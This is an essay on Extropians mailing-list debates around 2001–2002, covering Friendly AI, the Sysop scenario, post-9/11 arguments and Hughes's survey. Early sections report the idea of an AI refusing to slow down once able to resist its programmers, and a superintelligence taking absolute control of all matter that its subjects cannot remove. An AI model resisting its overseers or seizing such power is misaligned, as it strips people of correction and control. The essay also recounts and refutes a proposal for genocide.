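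However, an AI can refuse to slow down only once it is strong enough to resist its programmers. Before that, they can pause it, limit its hardware or leave it switched off, so the argument is only a reason not to leave the slowdown too late. Yudkowsky admitted that more time with a near-human AI might be nice, but said that a good design should make it unnecessary. Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone would have a good design by then, and Yudkowsky didn't answer that. His point about rivals is better, because one careful project can't slow down all the others by pausing.

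### What the Sysop would do

Samantha Atkins was also uneasy about "the SysOp coming and saving us all." A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer. In the Sysop Scenario, a Friendly superintelligence would control all matter within its reach and stop people from harming anyone who did not want to be harmed, but would otherwise leave people alone.

The Singularity Institute had a more modest-sounding term, "Transition Guide," for an AI that would safely develop nanotechnology and whatever came after it, and use them to see humanity through the Singularity. The Sysop was one guess about what such an AI might then decide to do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that the first AI to improve itself past human level would have nearly absolute physical power whether anyone liked it or not. He argued that people distrust such power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that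 an AI without that tendency could hold it without using it in any way we would find obnoxious.

Some list members had been arguing about the Sysop since March. Yudkowsky had explained that people would own their own "computronium" (matter turned into computing hardware) but would have to control it through the Sysop, and would get an error message if they tried to violate someone's rights. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that his own nanobots would make his computronium, but the Sysop would still tell him what he couldn't do with it. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics was to name one concrete thing they ought to be able to do that a Sysop would not allow.

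This is a good answer to Worley, since most of the obvious candidates involve hurting someone. It does not work as well against Jim Fehlinger, who was worried about the Sysop itself. Fehlinger pointed out that the Sysop would have to be able to outthink any group of its clients in case they conspired against it. He also asked what would happen if it changed in some unforeseen way, since it would be in charge forever. When he suggested that someone might program it to stop, Yudkowsky objected that a Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided to take on the role, not something programmed to do it. That reply depends on the Sysop staying Friendly, which was what Fehlinger was asking about.

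### Sandberg's case against it

The longest argument about the Sysop began on August 1, in a discussion of American limits on stem cell research. A subscriber who posted as Reason said that a free society could defend itself against people who wanted to end its freedom only by becoming repressive too. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, suggested that technology might offer a way out, and mentioned the Sysop. Leitl said he preferred "the Santa scenario, reindeer, elves, sleigh, and all."

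Brian Atkins did not want to spend his life defending himself against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI, and he thought a single hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. On August 3 he asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" and invited people to name other possibilities.

Sandberg described one the same day, a society that never settles down, in which disasters happen but people keep developing countermeasures. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyze, and that simple solutions like relinquishment or a Sysop would always sound better. He then explained why he thought a Sysop would not work.

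His first argument was that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can determine whether they are dangerous. The Sysop would have to either confine people to things it knew were safe, which went against much of what transhumanists wanted, or let some undecidable risks through. It might even run into something deadly while looking for threats, and if it had kept people from spreading out, there might be no survivors.

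He then compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who can't rule well without accurate information about what everyone wants, which no human ruler can have. An AI might have it, but it would have to process about as much information as the whole society, and to grow whenever anything else became more complex. Either the Sysop would have to limit growth, or society would end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

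Sandberg also thought the choice between a Sysop and death rested on the debatable assumptions that certain technologies are instantly and totally devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible. He said that if people presented the question as settled, they would stop examining those assumptions and make it easy for the movement's enemies to say that transhumanists wanted a computer to rule the world.

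### Brian Atkins's replies

Brian Atkins compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people can build on top of it. He did not accept that the Sysop would have to grow with the whole society, arguing that it would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being around. Once it had evaluated something new, he said, it could store the result and send copies of itself wherever needed.

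The despot comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Sysop would mainly have to know whether the people affected by an action had consented to it, not what everyone wants, and it could often ask them. But Brian Atkins had no answer to Fehlinger's point from March that matching the cleverest individual is not enough if a thousand slightly less clever ones can work together.

On undecidable threats, he said the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to find out what it did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. Suppose the Sysop finds a device that is searching for a number with some unusual property and will release a plague if it succeeds. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. A simulation can show that the device is dangerous if the search succeeds while the Sysop is watching, but a search that has found nothing after a billion steps may still succeed on the next one.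 The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The same reasoning rules out a general method for determining whether a program will ever do something harmful.

Powell (2009) pointed out on another mailing list, in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, that the proof applies only to computers with infinite memory. A finite machine has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a large enough observer could wait to see which. In practice, the wait could be far too long. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So Sandberg's argument still works in principle if we replace "undecidable" with "too hard to decide in time."

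The Sysop could instead allow only things it could prove safe. This would not forbid everything, because engineers can often build something in a way that makes a proof possible. But it would forbid many harmless things only because nobody had found a proof. Sandberg objected to this limit on growth.

Brian Atkins would have done better to reply that if the Sysop controls all matter, it doesn't have to predict what the device will do. It can let the search run and block the plague when the device tries to release it, which is how Yudkowsky's error messages were supposed to work. This would handle many of the undecidable cases, but not a threat that could disable the Sysop first, or one that the Sysop did not recognize as harmful until too late.

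In his last reply, he said he was still waiting for a better plan and that gambling didn't count as one. He added that humanity's survival of the nuclear age so far did not mean it would survive six billion individuals with much greater powers. Asking critics for an alternative is fair, but the lack of one would not show that a Sysop was possible or safe.

Bradbury also offered an alternative. He pointed out that our immune systems already protect us from hostile microbes without constant attention, and argued that dangerous nanotechnology would give off enough heat for people to detect it. Brian Atkins asked how anyone could have an effective immune system against a superintelligence without constantly upgrading just to stay alive, and what would happen to the Amish. This was Atkins's strongest point in the exchange, because people who defend themselves individually are free only if they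 can keep up. Bradbury weakened his side's case by suggesting that matter used for human bodies might be put to more efficient use.

By then the Singularity Institute was trying to stop discussing the Sysop. Brian Atkins told Sandberg that the institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website months earlier, in favor of the term "Transition Guide."

### Is it coercion to stop coercion?

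Reason asked what would stop a group of people from using their freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a tyranny. If the Sysop stopped them by force, Reason argued, its subjects were not free, and the scheme sounded like socialist central planning. Brian Atkins replied that the only coercion would come from the people trying to coerce others. He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop if they convinced it that this was the Friendliest thing to do.

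The Australian writer Russell Blackford thought there was no paradox here. A democracy can have a rule against abolishing democracy, and a libertarian society can have a constitution that protects liberty from a passing majority. Blackford said the answer depends on whether people want whatever free choices produce or want liberty itself. If they want liberty itself, they may need institutions that limit what those choices can produce. He borrowed this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, and added that the Sysop might have other problems, as Sandberg had said.

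Blackford's argument is better than Brian Atkins's because Blackford admits that the institutions use force and then justifies it. But a large enough majority of the population could amend his constitution, while the Sysop's subjects could only try to persuade the Sysop. If it was wrong about Friendliness, it might be wrong about their arguments too. Brian Atkins's comparison with the American constitution fails for the same reason.

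### Who criticized the design?

No point-by-point review of version 1.0 seems to have appeared on the list in June or July. Some subscribers argued before reading about Friendly AI. In April, when John Marlow raised the danger of an AI's subgoal overriding its supergoal, Yudkowsky replied that Marlow had reinvented a problem the draft already dealt with, and told him to follow the links. On July 7, the AI developer Christopher McKinstry, who expected machines to defeat humans in a struggle over resources, made one more point before going to read about Friendly AI.

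The closest anyone came to addressing the goal system in Creating Friendly AI was an exchange a week before version 1.0 came out. Yudkowsky had begged people to distinguish supergoals from subgoals, but More was not convinced that there were any supergoals in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky asked where the chain of reasons ended if every goal was only a means to another. That's a fair question, although someone's goals might support each other without any one of them coming first.

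The cryptographer Hal Finney made the most detailed objection. He said that plants and bacteria have goals too, so it was odd that some goals should become desirable in themselves as soon as a creature had a mind. He suspected that all our goals came down to survival and spreading our genes, and pointed out that people are often wrong about their own motives. Yudkowsky replied that a thermostat behaves as if it had a goal without representing one. He added that evolution selected for reproduction but gave us a desire for sex, so people use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

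That answers the point about genes, but not Finney's remark that we don't always know our true goals. Yudkowsky replied to that, "Yes, that's quite right. What of it?" The remark mattered a great deal to his own plan, because the AI would learn its supergoal from people. He could have said that his theory of shapers, under which the AI looks for the causes of people's moral judgments, was meant to deal with this.

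In July, Sandberg wrote that safety was always a matter of probability. He grouped "pre-programmed friendliness" with locks and encryption, as barriers that make bad behavior harder but do not reward good behavior. Yudkowsky objected to "pre-programmed," since the AI was supposed to absorb how humans correct their goals, not just a fixed goal. The correction was important because Friendliness was about what the AI would want, whereas a lock stops someone from doing what he wants. It did not affect Sandberg's point about probability, which applies to designs as well as locks.

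More detailed questions about the design went to SL4, a separate mailing list about the Singularity. In June 2002, a reader there asked why Yudkowsky had chosen volition-based Friendliness, and was told that it was the best model of morality he could come up with.

On the Extropians list that same month, Leitl said he wasn't criticizing any details of the design "because I don't know them." He called the book unreadable and wanted direct answers on the list. He objected to absolute enforcement by a "manmade god," whatever rules it followed. Yudkowsky complained that people were once again confusing the Sysop Scenario with the basic principles of Friendly AI, and said he should never have raised the subject. He also said he saw no moral difference between physically blocking a gunshot and threatening the shooter with prison, except that blocking it worked better.

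He was right that an AI could be Friendly without becoming a Sysop. But the Singularity Institute's own people had introduced the Sysop, and Brian Atkins had presented it as the only known alternative to death. Leitl also pointed out that anyone who builds an AI able to choose such a future is already making a large decision for everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he would have no undue influence over what the AI chose, but that would be true only if the design worked.

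### Hibbard and the politics of AI

Neither Leitl nor Sandberg had said much about who would pay for the AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that neglecting this question was the proposal's fundamental error. He posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and another AI mailing list on May 9, 2003. Hibbard (2003) argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar ones, so corporations and governments would own them and make them value profit or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force those owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

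Hibbard, who had read the design, complained that it relied on words like "valid," "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, which left the AI's owners free to define them as they liked. He also said that the book's full definition of Friendliness required an AI to understand most humans in depth, so the definition could not guide an AI until the AI was already superintelligent.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that accidents were the danger, not conflicts of interest. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a particular set of values could also give it a fair one, and that anyone fighting over the values without that knowledge was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide." He doubted that government inspectors could look at a design and tell whether it was safe, and said he couldn't write rules that would protect a project whose researchers did not already understand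 the problem. He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and that the theory still needed a full account of how to teach the AI.

The point about inspectors is a problem for Hibbard, because an agency can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to write. But Yudkowsky also found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would use that skill for something "small and mean." He had given up the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good by itself, but he was assuming much the same thing about researchers. Even if he was right about them, their employers might have worse motives.

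In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) said that Yudkowsky's 2004 revision had removed the undefined terms, but he thought it still neglected politics.

### The debate of January 2026

By the time More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online on January 9, 2026, Yudkowsky supported much of what Leitl had asked for. According to Mindplex, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that nobody can inspect large language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centers in countries that broke it. He would count that as a success as long as humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

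In 2002 he had told Leitl that efforts to slow AI down would hold back universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He repeatedly asked how anyone could stop the rest. The bombing is his answer, and it shows how much force he thinks a real pause would take.

More argued that not building advanced AI was also risky, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might prevent it. Others in the debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. Their approach was close to Sandberg's view in 2001 that safety is a matter of probability. Layers help if the people in charge survive the first failure and can fix the flaw. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to, and his view has hardly changed since he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* on the assumption that there would be no second chance. Vita-More said that the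 four of them had known each other for decades and were all good people, but were "not aligned."

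## War, the state and the list after September 11

Months before the attacks, some subscribers already thought the list carried too much news. On April 26, 2001, Brian Atkins complained that newcomers, trolls and "gibbering incompetents" had made it almost unusable. He listed subject lines from 1996, such as "Controlling AI" and "The Great Filter," and recent ones about gun control, mad cow disease and fluoridation. He said he had picked the 1996 subjects at random but not how he had picked the recent ones, so the comparison doesn't prove much. He wrote that the list had become "little more than a current events chat list," although it still had plenty of good threads. He hoped members would improve it before the publicity for EXTRO 5 brought in visitors.

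Mike Lorrey, who replied on June 9, had also noticed the change. He thought many of the old subjects had become mainstream news or run into present-day politics, and that he and others were right to spend their time fighting the "luddites" who opposed new technology. "Dreaming about the future is useless when you are living in a concentration camp," he wrote. Samantha Atkins said this took the prize for purple prose, and Harvey Newstrom pointed him to Pro-Act. Apart from the concentration camp comparison, Lorrey's argument is reasonable, because a law against cloning or stem cell research could delay the future that Brian Atkins wanted to discuss, but it doesn't justify the thread on fluoridation.

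### Extropic bits

Daniel Ust, a libertarian subscriber, wanted the United States to bring its forces home, stop foreign aid and return the money to taxpayers. Late on September 11, Bradbury (2001), in *EXTROPIAN MORALITY*, told Ust that he was not an extropian. Bradbury argued that extropians fight entropy, which means the loss of information. He said the attack had destroyed information in the minds of the dead and in firms that would probably not survive. The wars in Kuwait and the Balkans had also destroyed information, he said, and without American intervention they might have spread and damaged the American economy. He thought the worst "extropic sin" of governments was failing to stop the genocides in central Africa. He asked extropians to put aside their personal beliefs and work out which policy would produce the most "extropic bits."

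Bradbury also thought the American government had spent his taxes more extropically than he had spent the rest of his income. He guessed that this was because individuals can gratify themselves, while governments can only try to preserve themselves. If Ust disagreed, Bradbury wrote, he would have to show that most Americans spent money more extropically than their government did.

Ust replied the next morning, "By what measure?" He agreed that the crime deserved punishment, but he thought governments generally increased entropy, by which he meant social disorder. At home, he said, they fought a war on drugs, kept useful medicines off the market and protected inefficient car makers, which made it easier to take wealth than to create it. Abroad, he argued, outside powers prolonged conflicts by giving money and weapons to small groups of militants. On central Africa, he replied that intervention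 in Somalia had not worked.

Ust asked a good question, and Bradbury had no answer. In information theory, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. By this measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a novel, because the next letter is harder to predict. A government that maximized bits would fill libraries with random letters. Bradbury could have said that only useful information is extropic, but then he would have needed another way to decide what is useful.

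Counting information also doesn't explain why deaths matter. If a firm keeps copies of its records in another city, it loses no information when its office burns down. An old scholar's mind may hold far more information than a small child's, but hardly anyone would say this makes the child's death less bad. More's definition of extropy also included vitality and capacity for improvement, which fit the child better, but neither has a unit of measurement.

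Ust had no way to measure disorder either. He listed bad policies but left out what the government had done well, such as funding the research network that grew into the Internet. The failure in Somalia does not show that troops would have failed to save people in Rwanda, where hundreds of thousands died while other governments stayed out.

### Revenge and civil liberties

Jerry Mitchell wrote on September 12 that countries hiding terrorists were as guilty as the hijackers, and that the United States should bomb them to dust. Ust replied that by this logic people might as well exterminate the species, since there would be no terrorism without life. This is a fair answer to anyone who cares only about getting rid of terrorists. Ust was less convincing when he blamed the Second World War for forty years of Cold War, because he compared the result with freedom rather than with an Allied defeat.

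Barbara Lamar wanted harsh treatment for the people responsible for the attacks, to deter others, but she opposed revenge. In modern wars, she said, ordinary people suffer for their leaders' quarrels. She thought Americans should first look at their own past behavior, including their support for dictators and their need for oil.

In *Impact on history*, Yudkowsky (2001) admitted uneasily that he was not in shock. He thought people were trying to make the attack one of the great events of history because they did not want thousands to have died for nothing. He expected useless security measures and then the bombing of "some dirt-poor country," which would kill more people than the attack had and make the United States more hated.

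The next day, Yudkowsky explained that he was not a pacifist. He could accept a ground war to remove the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, because it might delay the day when terrorists used weapons of mass destruction, but he could not accept air strikes that only punished civilians. He added that anyone willing to see 100,000 Afghan civilians die to prevent the nuclear bombing of New York and Chicago should be equally willing to accept 100,000 American civilian deaths. This test rules out valuing foreign lives less than American ones, but it doesn't address whether the war would prevent the bombing.

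Other subscribers were more afraid of what Western governments would do at home. Christian Szegedy expected them to pass draconian laws against private communication and cryptography. The British writer Charlie Stross agreed. He compared the attacks with the conflict in Northern Ireland, which had killed 3,000 people over thirty years in a country of 58 million, or about 52 per million. He guessed that the attacks had killed 10,000 people in a country of 260 million, or about 38 per million. (The true toll was nearly 3,000.) He nevertheless predicted that Americans would get thirty years' worth of intrusive security in a week. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, a little over six weeks after the attacks.

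Stross was right about the numbers, but a thirty-year average is a poor guide to the risk of a new kind of attack. Sandberg had a different reason for caution. He thought that distress made people fall back on quick, familiar responses when they should be thinking, and that frightened citizens could do an open society far more harm than the terrorists had. He worried particularly about encryption law.

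### "Is genocide the logical solution?"

On September 16, Bradbury (2001), in *TERRORISM*, applied his accounting to Afghanistan. He and Yudkowsky had separately estimated that the world lost about 50 million lives for every year it had to wait for technologies that would end ageing and death. A delay of six months would therefore cost

50 million × 0.5 = 25 million lives

which was roughly the population of Afghanistan. If the Afghans, or the people they supported, delayed these technologies by more than that, he argued, the value of their lives was negative, and "a plan of genocide" seemed justified. He went on to consider how many nuclear missiles it would take.

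Even if all lives count equally and nothing else matters, this calculation is wrong. Bradbury needed to know how much delay the bombing would prevent, minus any it caused. If it brought the technologies forward by one month, it would save about 4 million lives and kill up to 25 million people. Samantha Atkins pointed out that the 50 million were dying mostly of causes unrelated to the Taliban, so wiping out the Taliban would hardly speed anything up. She added that the trained fighters were spread over at least 23 countries.

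Sandberg called the post evil. He also thought it ignored how other countries would react. He expected them to arm themselves against the United States and find it easier to justify their own genocides, just as weapons were becoming more powerful. But his main objection was ethical. In a longer reply the next day, he distinguished a person's practical value for some goal, which can be negative, from human dignity, which everyone has. He argued that others may stop a dangerous man, and may kill him if there is no other way, but may not kill people for being in the way. He asked how oppressed Afghan women had used force against anyone. He added that if usefulness to the Singularity decided who could live, Bradbury might as well bomb Redmond, the home of Microsoft, to get better software.

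Mark Walker defended the form of Bradbury's argument but not its conclusion. Sandberg had accused Bradbury of sacrificing people to the Singularity, much as fascists sacrificed them to the nation. Walker replied that Bradbury wanted the Singularity in order to save lives. Walker thought it could be right to kill one innocent person to save 10,000. But he would not sacrifice millions when nobody knew whether the bombing would start a global war, or whether the Singularity was possible and would save anyone.

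Walker was right about the original sum, in which an Afghan life counted as much as any other. But Bradbury (2001) soon abandoned that equality. On September 17, in *MORALITY*, he valued the victims of the attack by their lost earnings: 5,000 people at $50,000 a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. He then asked how many Afghan lives were worth that much. If an Afghan earned $500 a year, 30 years of his life would be worth $15,000 by the same method, and it would take 500,000 Afghans to equal the 5,000 dead. This method measures how rich people are, and it fails Yudkowsky's test.

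Yudkowsky told Walker that people may sacrifice their own lives but "don't get to decide" to sacrifice someone else's. He made an exception for wars against governments that sponsored terrorism, because he believed terrorist groups would directly threaten the survival of life on Earth. Civilians in such a war would die because a tyrant was hiding behind them, not because anyone had judged them worthless, which is an important difference from Bradbury's plan. But the exception depends on a forecast, so Walker's point about ignorance applies to it too.

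Hal Finney thought the trouble was the idea that the end justifies the means. In *AI's at risk from viral memes ??* (2001), Bradbury asked him why it mattered how they got to an extropian future, since an advanced society could do without guilt and delete the unpleasant parts from its collective memory. Deleting the memory would not undo the killing, and the suggestion was odd coming from Bradbury, who had said five days earlier that extropians were against the destruction of information.

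Bradbury apologized to anyone he had upset and admitted that his proposal might contradict itself, but he insisted on his right to be heard. Sandberg agreed that people should be able to say anything on the list, as long as others tore the evil ideas to shreds. He was dismayed that so many critics had worried about how the post would look rather than what was wrong with it, though he too had warned that it would "haunt us all" in the archives. On the morning of September 17, Bradbury suggested that the Extropian Principles might be incomplete, and two hours later he said he would sit back and reflect. Sandberg replied that the Principles had never claimed to be a complete philosophy, and that extropians should look for answers in the humanist and liberal traditions behind them.

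Damien Broderick was "nearly in despair" at what people he respected had been writing. Ken Clements thought the thread had destroyed the group, though its members didn't know it yet.

### The quarrel over Afghanistan

In *META*, Burch (2001) asked everyone on September 15 to tone down the rhetoric, but made clear that he supported the use of force. Two days later he explained the uproar by saying that the list attracted young people with a scientific or technical background who had read a lot of science fiction, which uses radical plot devices casually, and that this did not prepare them to discuss politics in a crisis. Yudkowsky, who was 22, replied "Oh? Really?" to this explanation.

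James Rogers complained, much as Brian Atkins had in April, that the list had lost its long-term perspective. Samantha Atkins replied that list members were people trying to make sense of what was happening as well as extropians, and that playing amateur general was not a total waste of time. On September 26, Mania (2001) asked, *What is the Extropian answer to war?* He had suggested dropping food on Afghanistan, as Allied aircraft had supplied Berlin during the Soviet blockade.

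Finney (2001), in *Extropian Principles*, had already searched the seven principles for guidance. He found Open Society and Self-Direction the most relevant, and thought extropians should consider how to open up Arab societies over the long term. Two days earlier, however, he had doubted whether outsiders had any right to kill the Taliban's leaders and set up a parliament. In reply to Mania's question, Bryan Moss jokingly proposed drugging the water supply of closed societies and establishing democracy while everyone was calm. When Sandberg objected, Moss replied seriously that nobody had clearly defined how an open society should treat the members of a closed one. The Principles were not much help with this because they described the society extropians wanted for themselves.

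American bombing began on October 7. Samantha Atkins became the list's best-known critic of the war, and John Clark became her fiercest opponent. On October 27, Bokov (2001) wrote in *Guys, take it easy on Sam. She IS an Extropian* that Atkins was not the sort of radical who frees laboratory mice. Yudkowsky said she needed no protection because she had deliberately studied rationality and could hold her own against the entire list, but Lorrey replied that she had not displayed that rationality.

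On November 23, she announced that she would stop writing about Afghanistan on the list because her posts brought her little but abuse. Stross urged her to continue. He called her the list's most intelligent commentator on the subject and said she was right in the long term that human behavior needed to change fundamentally.

In *The War on the List*, Burch (2001) agreed with Clark on nearly every point but told him he had gone too far. Burch had called Jeremy Rifkin "a dangerous moron," which he considered acceptable because Rifkin was not a subscriber. He also argued that people should raise doubts before or after a war, not at the height of a battle, when doubts could weaken people's resolve. But waiting until a war ends to mention a mistake makes it impossible to correct the mistake during the war, and American forces stayed in Afghanistan until 2021.

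Bradbury remarked that arguing with Samantha Atkins day after day would not bring anyone back to life. One subscriber replied by suggesting a temporary moratorium on talk about Afghanistan and the Middle East.

### A list for libertarians

Some libertarians wanted a place where they did not have to defend their views. On October 3, Whitaker (2001) invited them, in *'exi-liberty' list created*, to a new forum for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings." Most of the talk there was about getting guns and training with them. A list called exi-freedom already existed, but Whitaker was tired of its owner, apparently a Republican, who had drawn people Whitaker respected into long, fruitless political arguments.

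More replied the next day that Whitaker was free to run such a list but could not call it "exi-liberty," because the Extropy Institute did not sponsor it. He said exi-freedom would have to change its name too. He suggested "extropic-libertarians," and said that if he, Burch and Vita-More ever started a list for scuba divers, they would call it "extropians-scuba." More objected only to the use of the institute's name. The rule also made outsiders less likely to mistake a forum about guns for an official one, which was useful to an institute that no longer required its members to be libertarians.

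### Hughes's paper and the survey

That change had not settled how libertarian the extropians were. In October 2000, Perry Metzger, who had set up the list, recalled that its members differed from other transhumanists in that they were all libertarians. Samantha Atkins asked where that was "written in stone." In *Are Extropians Libertarian?*, Newstrom (2000) agreed with Metzger and quoted the list's 1993 welcome message.

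James Hughes raised the question again in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which he wrote for an academic conference in November 2001. He mentioned the paper to the list on November 10 in *Nichols' posthuman politics* (2001), a reply to a subscriber who wanted to start a transhumanist political project. Hughes argued that transhumanism had "no intrinsic political economy." Someone who wanted faster scientific progress could leave it to the market, have the state pay for it, or combine market research with a generous welfare state.

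On January 6, 2002, Hughes posted the abstract and asked for comments. He wrote that transhumanism had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and was generally a militant version of that culture's libertarianism. He also mentioned the emergence of "neo-Nazi" transhumanism. Hughes sat on the executive committee of the World Transhumanist Association, a broader and less libertarian organization that he hoped would give the movement a new direction.

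Yudkowsky urged Hughes to take "neo-Nazi" out of the abstract, because people who read no further would remember only that transhumanism had something to do with Nazism. He said the whole affair involved only "a lone idiot" who had tried to join a webring, a group of websites that link to one another, and that the webring had shut down and reorganized rather than accept him. According to the paper, the man's site already belonged to the webring when Hughes exposed it. The webring's owner disbanded it instead of expelling the site, and some of the former members joined the man's new webring. So Yudkowsky was right that there was no large movement, but the man was not quite alone. By March, Hughes had changed the abstract to describe how transhumanists reacted to "a small group of neo-Nazis" who had tried to attach themselves to transhumanism.

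Vita-More disputed Hughes's description of the ideas' origins as "white, male, affluent, American," but he kept the phrase. She listed seven pioneers, including the futurist FM-2030, who was born in Belgium to an Iranian family; herself, a former Green and Democrat; and More, who was British, "not affluent," and had supported Friends of the Earth as well as libertarianism. Her list shows that the ideas had more varied sources than Hughes suggested. It doesn't refute what he said about Internet culture, because several of these people had formed their views long before that culture existed.

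The March version also included a survey of list participants from February and March 2002. Of the respondents, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% held other political views, most of which favored a minimal state. More than 80% were male, and more than half were under 30. Hughes concluded that most extropians were still staunch libertarians, despite More's changes to the Principles.

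The figures support him on politics and sex, but they don't show whether the members were white, affluent or American. They also cover only people who were on the list in early 2002 and chose to answer, who may have differed from the movement's founders and from people who had already left. Hughes wrote that some women had left because of the list's "adolescent, hyper-masculine" style of argument. Nor can survey figures establish whether extropians had to be libertarians. Max More said they did not, and even by Hughes's figures, more than a quarter of the respondents were not libertarians, anarchists or members of the group that mostly wanted a minimal state.
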